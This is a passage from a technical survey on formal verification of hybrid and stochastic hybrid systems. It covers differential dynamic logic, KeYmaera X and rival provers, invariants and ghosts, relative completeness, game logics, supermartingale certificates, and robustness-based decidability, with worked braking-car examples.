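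(GF *a*₁ ∧ … ∧ GF *a*ₘ) → (GF *g*₁ ∧ … ∧ GF *g*ₙ).

If each assumption *a* about the surroundings holds infinitely often, the controller must make each goal *g* hold infinitely often. For a self-driving bus, one assumption could be that the crossing is clear, and the goals could be arrivals at each stop. The number of steps a synthesis algorithm needs grows only with the square of the number of states, where each step handles a whole set of states at once.

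The fragment allows only one "if … then" of this kind, so some LTL requirements do not fit. Others fit after a small change. For example, "whenever a passenger calls, the bus eventually comes" does not have the right form, but the modeller can add a yes-or-no variable that becomes true when a passenger calls and false when the bus arrives. The goal is then for this variable to be false infinitely often. Each such variable can double the number of states.

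## What can be proved in an expressive logic with human guidance?

None of the decidable classes of hybrid automaton suits an engineer whose model needs continuous speeds, unknown braking forces and a controller that repeats its cycle forever. The engineer can instead use a richer language and have a person supply the parts of the proof that no algorithm is guaranteed to find. According to *Certifying Differential Equation Solutions from Computer Algebra Systems in Isabelle/HOL* (2021), the dominant language for this is *differential dynamic logic* (dL), and the most advanced tool is KeYmaera X, a theorem prover built for dL.

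### Hybrid programs

In dL, a model is a short program. Platzer (2012), in *Dynamic Logics of Dynamical Systems*, builds these *hybrid programs* from six constructs:

| Construct | Written | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Assignment | *x* := *e* | Give *x* the value of *e*. |
| Test | ?*Q* | Continue if *Q* is true. Otherwise discard this run. |
| Choice | α ∪ β | Run either α or β. |
| Sequence | α; β | Run α, then β. |
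| Loop | α\* | Run α any number of times, possibly zero. |
| Differential equation | *x*′ = *e* & *Q* | Let *x* change at rate *e* for any length of time during which *Q* stays true. |

Other constructs follow from these. For example, "if *Q* then α, else β" is (?*Q*; α) ∪ (?¬*Q*; β), because only one of the two tests can succeed. Every hybrid automaton also has an equivalent hybrid program.

Suppose a car at position *x* with speed *v* must not pass a stop line at position *m*. It can accelerate at rate *A* or brake at rate *b*, and its controller runs at least once every *T* seconds. The model is

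(((?*C*; *a* := *A*) ∪ *a* := −*b*); *t* := 0; *x*′ = *v*, *v*′ = *a*, *t*′ = 1 & *v* ≥ 0 ∧ *t* ≤ *T*)\*

In each round, the controller may always brake, but may accelerate only if condition *C* holds. The car then moves for at most *T* seconds, and never backwards. Platzer also describes models in which the controller reacts to events, such as the car reaching a certain speed. These models are usually easier to verify, but their controllers are harder to build because they need continuous sensing.

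dL has two operators for making claims about a program. The *box* formula [α]*P* means that *P* is true after every run of α, and the *diamond* formula ⟨α⟩*P* means that *P* is true after at least one run. A run of the car program can end after any number of rounds and at any moment of the motion, so a box formula covers every moment of the trip. If "car" stands for the whole program, the safety claim is

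*v* ≥ 0 ∧ *A* ≥ 0 ∧ *b* > 0 ∧ *v*² ≤ 2*b*(*m* − *x*) → [car] *x* ≤ *m*.

### When the car may accelerate

The condition *v*² ≤ 2*b*(*m* − *x*) means that the car can still stop in time if it brakes now. Braking from speed *v* takes *v*/*b* seconds at an average speed of *v*/2, so the car needs *v*²/(2*b*) metres. At 20 metres per second, with *b* = 5, that is 40 metres.

Accelerating requires more room, because the controller may not run again for *T* seconds. In that time the car can travel *vT* + *AT*²/2 metres and reach a speed of *v* + *AT*, from which it must still be able to stop:

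*vT* + *AT*²/2 + (*v* + *AT*)²/(2*b*) ≤ *m* − *x*

Multiplying by 2*b* and collecting terms gives the condition *C*:

*v*² + (*A* + *b*)(*AT*² + 2*Tv*) ≤ 2*b*(*m* − *x*)

With *v* = 20, *b* = 5, *A* = 2 and *T* = 0.1, the left side is 400 + 7 × 4.02 = 428.14, so the car needs about 42.8 metres. It covers 2.01 metres while accelerating to 20.2 metres per second, then needs 40.80 metres to stop. If the controller ran only once a second, the car would need 69.4 metres, so the designer can also use the formula to calculate how much road a faster controller saves.

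### Proving the car safe

A proof about a loop needs an invariant, and here the invariant is *v*² ≤ 2*b*(*m* − *x*). It holds at the start by assumption, and it implies *x* ≤ *m* because *v*² is never negative. What remains is to show that one round of the loop preserves it. The rules of dL break this down into smaller claims:

1. A claim about every run of α ∪ β becomes two claims, one for accelerating and one for braking.
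2. In the accelerating case, the test ?*C* becomes an assumption that *C* is true.
3. The assignments disappear when the prover replaces *a* with *A* in one case and with −*b* in the other.
4. The prover replaces the differential equation with its solution. After *t* seconds, the speed is *v* + *at* and the position is *x* + *vt* + *at*²/2, and the invariant must hold for every *t* from 0 to *T* that keeps the speed from going negative.

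The remaining claims are ordinary algebra. If we call 2*b*(*m* − *x*) − *v*² the car's margin, the invariant is that the margin is at least zero. Braking leaves the margin unchanged, because the car's stopping distance shrinks by exactly the distance it travels. Accelerating for *t* seconds reduces the margin by (*A* + *b*)(*At*² + 2*tv*), and *C* guarantees that the margin is large enough for the full *T* seconds. For example, a car 45 metres from the line at 20 metres per second has a margin of 50. Accelerating for a tenth of a second reduces the margin by 28.14, to 21.86. Another tenth would reduce it by 28.42, which is more than remains, so the controller must now brake.

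This proof covers all permitted values of *A*, *b*, *T* and *m*. A person had to choose the condition and the invariant, but the rest is largely mechanical. dL can also prove that the braking condition is exact, meaning that if *v* ≥ 0 and *b* > 0, then *v*² ≤ 2*b*(*m* − *x*) is true if and only if braking keeps the car behind the line.

A box formula ignores runs that fail a test, so it can be true merely because a faulty test excludes them. Platzer's survey prints *C* with *x* − *m* where it should have *m* − *x*. With that misprint, a car short of the line would still be provably safe, but it could never accelerate, since the test would require a negative number to be at least as large as a positive one. A diamond formula stating that a stationary car far from the line can move forward would expose the mistake.

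### Real arithmetic

After these steps, the proof depends on formulas about real numbers that use addition, multiplication, comparisons, "for all" and "there exists". The logician Alfred Tarski showed that the truth of such formulas is decidable. The method is *quantifier elimination*, which replaces a formula with an equivalent one that has no "for all" or "there exists". If *v* ≥ 0 and *b* > 0, for example, the claim

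for all *t* ≥ 0, *x* + *vt* − *bt*²/2 ≤ *m*

is equivalent to *v*² ≤ 2*b*(*m* − *x*). An engineer can therefore use a failed proof to find a missing assumption. Platzer starts with the false claim that a braking car stays behind the line whenever it starts behind it. The rules reduce this claim to the formula above, and quantifier elimination reveals the speed limit that the engineer left out.

Real arithmetic is decidable, but deciding it can be slow. *Toward Structured Proofs for Dynamic Logics* (Bohrer and Platzer, 2019) describes it as unscalable because quantifier elimination takes doubly exponential time. The car's formulas are small enough that this doesn't matter. In larger proofs, the user often has to break the arithmetic into short lemmas so that the tool never has to process a single formula containing every variable.

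### Reasoning about motion without solving the equations

Many differential equations have no solution that this arithmetic can express. *Embedding Differential Dynamic Logic in PVS* (Slagel, Muñoz and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an aircraft that turns along a circle and then flies straight. During the turn, *x*′ = −*y* and *y*′ = *x*, so the solution involves sines and cosines. But proving that the aircraft stays on the circle *x*² + *y*² = *c*² doesn't require the solution. The rate of change of *x*² + *y*² is 2*xx*′ + 2*yy*′, which is −2*xy* + 2*yx*, or zero, so an aircraft that starts on the circle stays on it.

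This is a *differential invariant*. To prove that *e* ≥ 0 stays true during a motion, the prover differentiates *e*, substitutes the differential equations, and checks that the result is at least 0 wherever the motion is allowed. If the equations are polynomials, the check is again decidable arithmetic. The car's margin while braking is another example, because its rate of change is −2*bv* + 2*bv* = 0.

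Checking the rate of change only at points where the invariant already holds is unsound. Suppose *x*′ = 1 and *y*′ = *y*, and the proposed invariant is −(*x* − *y*)² ≥ 0, which is true only when *x* = *y*. At every such point the rate of change of the left-hand side is zero, so the invariant would pass this check. But if both variables start at zero, *y* stays at zero while *x* grows, so the invariant fails.

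Some true invariants fail even the correct check. In a skydiving example from Bohrer and Platzer, a diver under an open parachute falls at speed *w*, which changes at rate *g* − *pw*², where *g* is gravity and *p* is the parachute's drag. If *w* starts below *k* = √(*g*/*p*), it approaches *k* but never reaches it. The gap *k* − *w* therefore stays positive but always shrinks, so its rate of change is negative and the invariant *w* < *k* fails the check.

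The remedy is to add a *ghost*, a variable that exists only in the proof. Let *y* grow at rate (*p*/2)(*k* + *w*)*y*, starting from a value that makes *y*²(*k* − *w*) equal to 1. This product stays at 1 because *y*² grows at the same proportional rate as the gap *k* − *w* shrinks. For example, *y* is 2 when the gap is 1/4 and 10 when the gap is 1/100. The product could not be 1 if the gap were zero or negative, so the diver never reaches speed *k*. Somebody has to think of the ghost's equation, but the prover can then check it.

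A proof can also establish one differential invariant and then assume it when checking the next, a step called a *differential cut*. Platzer showed that differential cuts make more properties provable, unlike intermediate lemmas in ordinary first-order logic, which only shorten proofs. He also showed that ghosts make still more provable.

### What relative completeness means

Each rule of dL is sound, so everything it proves is true. But dL can't prove every true formula, because it can describe the whole numbers, and by Gödel's incompleteness theorem no sound proof system with computable rules can prove every truth about whole-number arithmetic. For instance, the formula ⟨*x* := 0; (*x* := *x* + 1)\*⟩ *x* = *n* is true exactly when *n* is 0, 1, 2 and so on. The same limit applies without loops, because a differential equation can produce a sine wave, which crosses zero at evenly spaced times,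 and a formula can use those times as whole numbers.

Platzer proved a weaker result, *relative completeness*. The rules of dL would be enough to prove every true dL formula, including those about loops, choices and switching, if we could use as axioms all true formulas that combine only real arithmetic and claims of the form "*F* holds however long the system follows this differential equation".

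Nobody can supply all those axioms, so the theorem doesn't give an algorithm. The sine-wave argument shows that no computable procedure lists every truth about differential equations without also listing falsehoods. The theorem does show that, with the rules for taking hybrid programs apart, every true claim can be proved from facts about differential equations and real arithmetic. Finding that proof may still require an invariant that nobody has thought of, and the theorem puts no limit on how long the search takes. Platzer also proved the reverse, that dL is complete relative to its discrete part, so proofs about continuous motion are in principle no harder than proofs about loops.

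Abou El Wafa and Platzer (2025) showed in *Differential Equations as Fixpoints and Games* that proof search can decide claims about differential equations if tiny disturbances don't change whether those claims are true.

### Other drivers

A box formula requires the car to be safe whatever choices the program makes. This is too strict when some of the choices belong to the car's own controller. *Differential game logic* (dGL; Platzer, 2014) adds one operator, written αᵈ, which hands the choices in α to a second player. Angel, the first player, makes the ordinary choices, including how often to repeat a loop and how long to follow a differential equation. Demon, the second, makes the choices marked with *d*. In dGL, [α]*P* means that Demon has a strategy that guarantees *P*, and ⟨α⟩*P* means that Angel has one.

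Consider again the two cars that meet head-on in a narrow lane and crash if they swerve to the same side. Let *o* be the other driver's choice and *c* the automated car's, with 1 for east and −1 for west. The formula

[(*o* := 1 ∪ *o* := −1); (*c* := 1 ∪ *c* := −1)ᵈ] *o* ≠ *c*

is true, but it would be false without the *d*, or if the automated car had to move first.

dL is enough for a single exchange like this one. The formula [*o* := 1 ∪ *o* := −1]⟨*c* := 1 ∪ *c* := −1⟩ *o* ≠ *c* makes the same claim. But two cars in traffic may respond to each other any number of times, and a dL formula has only a fixed number of boxes and diamonds. In dGL, the exchange can go inside a loop. Platzer proved that some dGL claims have no equivalent in dL. Abou El Wafa and Platzer showed that the difference disappears if both players can choose only rational numbers, which are all a digital controller can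 choose anyway.

A box formula counts a controller as safe even if all its tests fail. Games also fix this problem, because a player who has no permitted move loses. Both players in dGL see the whole state, so dGL does not directly cover the hidden information that makes POMDPs difficult.

A dL program also has a fixed list of variables, so it can model only a fixed number of cars. *Quantified* dL allows any number by writing *x*(*i*) and *v*(*i*) for the position and speed of car *i*, and new cars can join during a run. One of Platzer's conditions for safe traffic is that *v*(*i*)² < *v*(*j*)² + 2*b*(*x*(*j*) − *x*(*i*)) whenever car *i* is behind car *j*. With *b* = 5, a car travelling at 30 metres per second must be more than 50 metres behind one travelling at 20.

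### KeYmaera X and its rivals

KeYmaera X has a small core that contains the axioms of dL, and every proof must pass through it. A mistake in the proof-search code therefore cannot make a false claim pass, though it can waste time. The core takes the axioms as given, although *HHLPy* (Sheng, Bentkamp and Zhan, 2022) reports that KeYmaera X's proofs can be checked independently in two general-purpose provers, Isabelle and Coq. KeYmaera X also uses the commercial Wolfram Engine to solve equations and eliminate quantifiers, so errors in that program are a separate risk.

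Some researchers instead build tools for hybrid-system proofs inside a general-purpose prover. *Predicate Transformer Semantics for Hybrid Systems* (2019) gave the first full semantic framework for doing this. Slagel and colleagues built dL inside a prover called PVS and proved dL's rules as theorems instead of assuming them. Users can draw on a library of more than 38,000 proven lemmas, including facts about sine and other non-polynomial functions that dL excludes. They can also prove a single theorem about a whole class of hybrid programs, such as those with any number of aircraft.

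*Scalable Automated Verification for Cyber-Physical Systems in Isabelle/HOL* (Huerta y Munive, Foster and colleagues, 2024) offers similar advantages in Isabelle, along with vectors and matrices. In its main example, an aircraft avoids an intruder by flying straight or turning, and each manoeuvre has its own invariant. For straight flight, the invariant is that a certain quantity exceeds the sum of the two speeds. This quantity stays constant during the flight and would be zero in a collision, so the aircraft cannot collide. Isabelle calls outside provers to finish the algebra, then rebuilds their proofs from its own theorems, so the result does not depend on those provers being correct.

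The example also shows why a reader should check what a theorem covers. The theorem allows any starting position in which the two aircraft are not at the same point, but both invariants imply that the aircraft are more than one unit apart. If they start closer than that, the controller fails both of its tests and the program has no run that continues, so the theorem holds vacuously and does not show that the aircraft are safe.

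In 2021, *Certifying Differential Equation Solutions from Computer Algebra Systems in Isabelle/HOL* still listed weaker automation as a disadvantage of Isabelle compared with KeYmaera X. Huerta y Munive and colleagues now report performance at least as good as that of specialised provers on essential tasks.

HHL Prover, which also runs inside Isabelle, uses a different modelling language called HCSP, which can describe processes that run in parallel and exchange messages. HCSP also differs from dL in when continuous motion stops. If *x* starts at 0 and grows at rate 1 while *x* < 5, an HCSP program always stops at exactly 5. In dL, the motion can stop at any moment while *x* is below 5 and never reaches 5, so "*x* is 5 at the end" is true only in HCSP. Sheng and colleagues say that HHL Prover is hard to learn because users need to know Isabelle and apply complicated rules by hand. They built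 HHLPy, a simpler tool for HCSP programs without parallel processes, in which the user writes invariants into the program and automatic solvers do the rest of the proof.

### How much expert work a proof takes

Sheng and colleagues compared HHLPy with KeYmaera X on KeYmaera X's own benchmark problems. KeYmaera X had one set of results with detailed proof scripts and another in which people supplied only hints such as invariants.

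| Benchmarks | KeYmaera X, full scripts | KeYmaera X, hints only | HHLPy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 basic problems | 58 | 55 | 50 |
| 141 nonlinear problems | 108 | 95 | 103 |

Eight of HHLPy's ten failures on the basic problems happened because HCSP could not express the model. HHLPy needed only a couple of annotations for each of the 153 problems it solved. This suggests that once someone has found the right invariants, a full proof script adds fairly little. It is weaker evidence about the total labour, because Sheng and colleagues took most of the annotations from existing KeYmaera X proofs, and the comparison does not measure how long people originally spent finding them.

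A cruise controller that Sheng and colleagues verified gives a better idea of that work. The speed *v* should stay between 13.5 and 16.5 metres per second, starting from 14. The controller also keeps a running total *I* of past errors in speed, which starts at 700. The proof needed this invariant:

1.3(*I* − 750)² − 198(*I* − 750)(*v* − 15) + 12192(*v* − 15)² ≤ 5542

Given this line, the tool generated seven conditions and a solver proved them all. The line is not obvious from the requirement, but an engineer who knows standard linear control theory can calculate it. Nonlinear systems often have no such method, and most of HHLPy's failures on the nonlinear problems came from missing invariants or arithmetic that took too long.

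Bohrer and Platzer found that building proofs about larger systems by pointing and clicking in KeYmaera X becomes tedious, while writing programs that search for proofs takes skill. They designed a proof language, Kaisar, to make long proofs easier to write and maintain, for instance by letting the author refer directly to a variable's earlier value. Using language models to find proofs may reduce this work further.

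Experts have nevertheless completed proofs for systems of practical importance. Platzer lists surgical robots, collision avoidance for aircraft on curved paths, the cooperation protocol of the European Train Control System, and left-turn assistance for cars. Some nontrivial proofs were fully automatic. For the harder ones, Platzer considers human guidance an advantage, because a system's designers often already know the invariants that are supposed to keep it safe.

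## What changes when chance is added to hybrid systems?

The car in the dL proof had a braking rate *b* and a longest time *T* between runs of its controller. Some disturbances have no limit. For example, if the delay before the controller next runs follows an exponential distribution, it can be arbitrarily long, although long delays are rare. A proof that must cover every possible behaviour then fails unless the modeller excludes the rare long delays. A *stochastic hybrid system* adds chance to a hybrid system, so a verifier can instead bound the probability of a crash.

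### Switches, jumps and noisy motion

Chance can affect when a hybrid system switches modes, as when a radar fails at a random moment. It can also affect jumps, as when a robot's leg hits the ground and takes off at a partly random speed. Finally, it can affect the motion itself, which requires a *stochastic differential equation*:

d*X* = *b*(*X*) d*t* + *σ*(*X*) d*W*

The *drift* *b* is the systematic rate of change, and *σ* is the strength of the noise. *W* is *Brownian motion*, the continuous limit of a random walk. Over *t* seconds it changes by a normally distributed amount with mean zero and variance *t*, regardless of its earlier changes. For a car in gusty wind, the drift of the speed would be the planned acceleration, and *σ* would represent the strength of the gusts.

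An engineer can't ignore the noise and analyse only the average. *Neural Continuous-Time Supermartingale Certificates* (Neustroev, Giacobbe and Lukina, 2024) discusses a quantity that grows at 40 per cent per second without noise. With noise of strength *σ*(*X*) = *X*, it becomes *X*₀ exp(−0.1*t* + *W*), where *X*₀ is its starting value and *W* is Brownian motion, and almost every run eventually shrinks to zero. The average still grows because a few runs become enormous.

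### Making sure that probabilities exist

Probability theory can't consistently assign a probability to every set of outcomes, only to those called *measurable*. Combining countably many measurable sets (at most as many as there are whole numbers) always gives another measurable set, but combining uncountably many may not. In a hybrid system, "the car crashes at some moment" combines one event for every instant, and there are uncountably many instants, so it may not be measurable.

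In 2011, Platzer introduced *stochastic differential dynamic logic* (SdL), which extends dL to stochastic hybrid systems. Its programs can draw random numbers, choose between two subprograms with given probabilities, and follow stochastic differential equations. Unlike dL programs, they have no nondeterministic choice, and their continuous motion stops only when the system leaves its allowed region. The expression ⟨α⟩*f* stands for the highest value that *f* reaches during a run of α. This value is random, and SdL can express bounds on the probability that it reaches a given level, such as a chance of at most 1/3 that *f* ever reaches 1.

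*Semantics and Axiomatization for Stochastic Differential Dynamic Logic* (Roberts, Kopylov and Nogin, 2021) identifies a gap in the proof that these probabilities always exist. The proof considers only rational times, which are countable, and treats every other time as a limit of rational ones. But a claim can be true only at a single irrational time. For example, if *x* starts at 0 and grows at rate 1 per second, *x*² = 2 is true only at √2 seconds. The probability still exists in this case, but the example shows that the argument doesn't work in general.

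The repair lets motion stop only at times on a countable list. A claim is valid if some list makes it true and adding more times never makes it false. In the example, the list must include √2. The repair can mislead a modeller if the unsafe set is too thin. Suppose *x* starts at 1 and follows pure Brownian motion, and only the exact value 0 is unsafe. The path is certain to reach 0 eventually, but the chance that it is exactly 0 at any listed time is zero, so "*x* is never 0" gets probability 1. Making every value up to 0 unsafe avoids the problem, because the path then spends whole intervals of time in the unsafe set.

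Roberts and colleagues also added nondeterministic choice, which is useful when part of a design is still undecided. Their logic evaluates the best choice separately for each random outcome, as if the chooser could see the future. If a program picks heads or tails and then tosses a coin, the logic gives a probability of 1 that some choice matches the toss. The more usual approach, which D'Argenio, Hartmanns and Petri (2026) follow in *Effective Stochastic Automata Model Checking by Interval Abstraction*, first fixes a strategy that depends only on the current state, then calculates its probability of success, which is 1/2 in this example. A safety proof can allow other drivers foresight, since this only makes them more dangerous, but allowing it to the car's own controller can make the controller look better than any real one.

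The revised logic also has a third truth value, "indeterminate", for runs in which a program fails. A modeller can make the controller fail when none of its tests succeeds. This prevents a faulty test from making a safety claim vacuously true, which can happen in dL.

### Programs that sample

In *An Adequate While-Language for Stochastic Hybrid Computation*, Neves, Proença and Souza (2025) designed a small programming language with loops, ordinary differential equations and random sampling, and built an interpreter that runs the programs and plots the results. They also gave the language a second, more abstract definition and proved that the two definitions agree.

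The main example is a cruise controller that starts 50 metres behind a car travelling at 10 metres per second. About once a second, it decides whether to accelerate or brake at 2 metres per second squared. If the leading car's acceleration varies randomly between −1 and 1, the controller can stay safe by always assuming −1. But if the time between decisions is one second plus an exponentially distributed delay, there is no worst case to assume, because the delay has no upper limit. With an average delay of an eighth of a second, each gap between decisions has about a 1 in 3,000 chance of exceeding two seconds, so this should happen about once an hour. In 50 simulated runs, collisions were rare but did occur.

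Neves and colleagues argue that earlier approaches could not handle such programs well. Logics in the dL family have known difficulties with programs that never terminate, and controllers are often meant to run forever. Replacing continuous time with small steps does not always work, because choosing the step size can be as hard as the original problem, especially if infinitely many events can occur in a finite time. Their own language leaves out stochastic differential equations and nondeterministic choice. Its interpreter only samples runs, and 50 runs provide little evidence about a one-in-a-million risk.

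### Supermartingale certificates

Some proofs can bound a probability without simulating the system or solving its equations. They use a *supermartingale*, a random quantity whose expected future value is never higher than its present value, like the wealth of a gambler who plays only fair or unfavourable games.

A *supermartingale certificate*, or *stochastic barrier certificate*, is a function *B* of the state that is never negative, is at least 1 on every unsafe state, and does not grow in expectation from any safe state. If such a function exists, the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state from a state *x* is at most *B*(*x*).

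To see why, imagine many runs from *x*, each of which stops if it reaches an unsafe state. At any later time, the expected average of *B* over these runs is at most *B*(*x*). *B* is at least 1 for each run that has reached an unsafe state and at least 0 for every other run, so the expected share of unsafe runs is also at most *B*(*x*), however long the runs last. The general result is called *Ville's inequality*.

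Consider a walk on the whole numbers that goes up by one with probability 0.4 and down by one with probability 0.6. It starts at 2, and 10 is unsafe. Let *B*(*x*) = 1.5^(*x* − 10), which is always positive and equals 1 at 10. Its expected value after one step is

0.4 × 1.5 *B*(*x*) + 0.6 × *B*(*x*)/1.5 = 0.6 *B*(*x*) + 0.4 *B*(*x*) = *B*(*x*).

The chance of ever reaching 10 is therefore at most *B*(2) = 1.5⁻⁸, or about 0.039.

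This bound is exact, but other valid certificates can give much weaker bounds. Replacing 1.5 with 1.2 gives a bound of 0.23. Replacing it with 1.6 gives no bound, because the function's expected value then grows by 1.5 per cent per step. A bound can also become less tight when the system changes. If the walk stops for good when it reaches 0, the true probability falls to about 0.022, but the original certificate still gives 0.039.

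Certificates of this kind can't give a useful bound if the danger never goes away. A car with a fixed chance of crashing at every step will crash eventually, so no certificate can bound its probability of crashing below 1. To bound the probability of failure within *n* steps, the verifier can instead let *B* grow by up to *c* per step in expectation, which gives a bound of *B*(*x*) + *cn*.

In continuous time, the certificate's expected rate of change must be zero or negative. For a function *f* of one variable, this rate is

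*b* *f*′ + ½*σ*² *f*″.

The second term accounts for noise, which raises the average of any function that curves upwards. For the growing quantity with noise, *b* = 0.4*x* and *σ* = *x*. If *f* = *x*^0.2, the first term is 0.08*x*^0.2 and the second is −0.08*x*^0.2, so they cancel. Dividing *f* by its value at 32 gives the certificate (*x*/32)^0.2, which equals 1/2 at *x* = 1. This bound is also exact, because half of the runs that start at 1 reach 32, although almost all of them eventually shrink to zero.

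Platzer turned this method into a proof rule for SdL. In the worked example, a point starts with *x*² + *y*² at most 1/3, a jump halves *x*, and the point then moves according to

d*x* = −(*x*/2) d*t* − *y* d*W*, d*y* = −(*y*/2) d*t* + *x* d*W*.

The drift reduces *x*² + *y*² at a rate of *x*² + *y*², and the noise raises its average at the same rate. The rule therefore proves that the probability of *x*² + *y*² ever reaching 1 is at most 1/3. If the certificate and the equations are polynomials, checking the certificate's rate of change is a decidable problem in real arithmetic. The bound is very loose here. The noise only pushes the point around its circle and the drift exactly cancels the outward spread, so the point never leaves the circle and the true probability is zero.

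### Searching for certificates

For polynomial systems, a computer can search for a polynomial certificate whose conditions reduce to sums of squares, which can't be negative. This method doesn't cover systems with sines or neural-network controllers. Neustroev and colleagues instead train a neural network to act as the certificate. They penalise it at sampled points where it breaks a condition, then divide the state space into small boxes and calculate bounds that hold throughout each box. If a box fails the check on the rate of change, they split it and try again. Their method also covers requirements to reach a target and stay there.

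*Reach-Avoid Certificates for Contact-based Stochastic Hybrid Systems* (Xia and Cosner, 2026) extended certificates to systems that must jump when they reach a guard, as a ball does when it hits the ground. Earlier certificates covered jumps at random times, on a timer or at moments the controller chose. The new certificate must decrease at some minimum rate between jumps and must not grow in expectation at a jump. If it is at most 1 at the start and at least *λ* on unsafe states, the system reaches its target before any unsafe state with probability at least 1 − 1/*λ*. The proof must also rule out infinitely many jumps in a finite time, so it assumes that every jump takes the system clear of the guard by some minimum margin.

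| System | State variables | Source of the certificate | Work to check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum with a neural controller (Neustroev and colleagues) | 2 | Trained neural network | About 15 seconds per attempt |
| Two linked quantities with proportional noise (Neustroev and colleagues) | 2 | Trained neural network | About 21 seconds per attempt |
| Probe drifting through debris (Xia and Cosner) | 2 | Linear programming | About 750,000 boxes |
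| Hopping robot (Xia and Cosner) | 2 | Linear programming | 380 boxes |
| Ball kicked past obstacles (Xia and Cosner) | 4 | Written by hand | About 580,000 boxes, plus a grid of resting positions |

These systems are small. Two cars that can steer need eight variables, since each has two coordinates, a speed and a heading. Here, a computer checks the certificate by dividing the state space into a finite grid, although researchers often recommend certificates because they avoid that step. With 100 intervals per variable, two variables give 10,000 boxes and eight give 10¹⁶.

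Checking only a sample of points would take less computation but could miss violations. Xia and Cosner's linear program enforces the conditions at grid points, and their box-based verifier found violations between those points in both automatic examples. For instance, the first certificate for the robot fell slightly below *λ* on the edge of the unsafe set.

The guarantees vary in how close they are to the true values. For the probe, Xia and Cosner could calculate the true probabilities separately. The certificate proves a success rate of at least 80 per cent across 93.6 per cent of the area where the true rate is that high. For the robot, it proves a success rate of at least 90 per cent, while 99.97 per cent of 6,000 simulated runs succeeded. It also proves that the average number of landings is at most 1,144, compared with about 14 in the simulations.

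The ball example shows that a certificate can also correct an untrusted controller. Before each kick, a filter checks whether the certificate's expected value would fall enough and whether the ball would stay clear of the obstacles. If either check fails, the filter substitutes a safer kick. The original controller hit an obstacle in 68 of 200 trials, and the filtered one in none.

A system may still be safe even if a search finds no certificate, as Samari, Abate and colleagues (2026) note in their survey *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems*. Some methods make a certificate easier to find by letting its value rise by a limited amount for a few steps, provided there is no net increase over every *k* steps. Others work from recorded data when no model is available, but they need statistical guarantees or assumptions about the system, such as a limit on how sharply its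 behaviour can change between nearby states.

It is still hard to tell which tools work best. In *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report*, Abate, Akbarzadeh and colleagues (2025) describe a friendly competition between tools for stochastic models. They introduced simplified benchmarks because some of the tools had not been directly comparable before.

Another option is to give up differential equations. D'Argenio and colleagues verify *stochastic automata*, whose only continuous variables are timers that start at random values and count down. These automata suit systems whose parts fail and get repaired at random times. The verification tool divides each timer's range into intervals with known probabilities and treats the exact value within an interval as nondeterministic. The resulting finite MDP gives upper and lower bounds on the true probabilities, and the tool works well on models of reasonable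 size. An older tool, ProHVer, applies the same idea to models with differential equations, but it must also compute which states the continuous motion can reach, which limits the size of the models it can handle.

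## Does ignoring infinitely fine distinctions make verification possible?

An engineer can ask only that a safety claim stay true under any small enough disturbance, without giving each disturbance a probability as a stochastic model does. This might avoid some of the undecidability results. The halving construction for hybrid automata, for example, depends on differences too small for any sensor to detect. Asarin and Bouajjani (2001), in *Perturbed Turing Machines and Hybrid Systems*, describe a folklore conjecture that undecidability comes from this kind of sensitivity and never occurs in "real" systems. The conjecture fitted the observation that some verification tools kept finishing in practice.

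### Which impossibility proofs need exactness

The halving construction relies on infinitely fine distinctions because its automaton waits until two variables are exactly equal. If each reading could be wrong by 0.001, the automaton could not tell a counter value of 10, stored as 1/1,024, from any larger value.

Other undecidability proofs don't depend on exactness. In *Robust Undecidability of Timed and Hybrid Systems*, Henzinger and Raskin (2000) represented each computation by a bundle of runs with slightly different timings, where older proofs used a single run. Reachability for rectangular automata therefore stays undecidable even if a run counts only when runs with nearly the same timing count too. It also stays undecidable if every guard and every range of rates excludes its endpoints, so that the automaton can't test for equality. Every bundle has some width, but the bundles share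 no minimum width. Dividing time into steps of a fixed size imposes a minimum and makes many such problems decidable.

Similarly, *Robust Parametric Reachability for Timed Automata* (Doyen, 2007) shows that reachability is undecidable for timed automata whose guards contain unknown constants, even if no guard tests for equality. Accepting an approximate answer does not always help either, since no algorithm can guarantee an error below 1/2 for reachability in every POMDP.

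Asarin and Bouajjani add noise to the system, so that at each step the state may land anywhere within ε of its exact next value. Suppose *x* starts at 1 and halves at every step. Without noise it never reaches 0, but there is no margin, because with any noise at all it eventually can. The value −1 is out of reach by a margin, since noise with an ε of 0.1 can't push *x* below −0.2.

They call a system *robust* if arbitrarily small noise makes no difference to what it can reach. For the robust systems they study, reachability is decidable because a computer can run two searches at once, one of which must finish. The first simulates the system without noise and stops if it reaches the target. The second covers the state space with finer and finer grids, allows for some noise in every move, and stops if a grid contains no path to the target. Neither search finishes for the halving system with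 target 0, which is not robust.

Noise alone does not make reachability decidable. Without noise, an algorithm can confirm every reachable state but not every unreachable one. If a state counts as reachable only when it can be reached under every amount of noise, the reverse is true.

This also explains why Henzinger and Raskin's restrictions were not enough. They remove fragile ways of reaching a state, but a system can still avoid a state with no margin for error. Martin Fränzle showed in 1999 that safety is decidable if every system in the class stays within a bounded region and is either unsafe or still safe with some noise, according to *A Survey on Continuous Time Computations* (2009).

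The conjecture is right about many systems in bounded spaces but wrong as a general explanation of undecidability. Blanc and Bournez (2023), in *Measuring robustness of dynamical systems*, point out that encoding a computer's memory in a bounded space must place some different memory contents arbitrarily close together. In an unbounded space, a system can store counters as whole numbers, which may grow without limit, and can tell 3 from 4 even with an error of 0.4.

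### Answers with a tolerance

An engineer often can't check in advance whether a problem is robust. *δ-Decidability over the Reals* (Gao, Avigad and Clarke, 2012) proves that for any class of formulas whose truth is undecidable, robustness to a given tolerance is undecidable too. It also gives a method that doesn't need this check. The user picks a tolerance δ > 0, and the solver reports either that the constraints can't be satisfied or that they can be if loosened by δ, which means replacing each constraint of the form *e* ≥ 0 with *e* ≥ −δ. Every variable must have a bounded range.

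Suppose a car brakes from 20 metres per second at 5 metres per second squared. If it starts *d* metres from an obstacle, the gap after *t* seconds is *d* − 20*t* + 2.5*t*². The solver has to find a time *t* between 0 and 4 at which the gap is at most zero. Setting δ to one centimetre loosens this constraint to a gap of at most one centimetre.

| Starting distance | Smallest gap | Collision? | Solver's answer |
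|---|---|---|---|
| 41 m | 1 m | No | Impossible |
| 40.001 m | 1 mm | No | Either answer is allowed |
| 40 m | 0 | Yes, just touching | Possible if loosened |
| 39 m | Below 0 | Yes | Possible if loosened |

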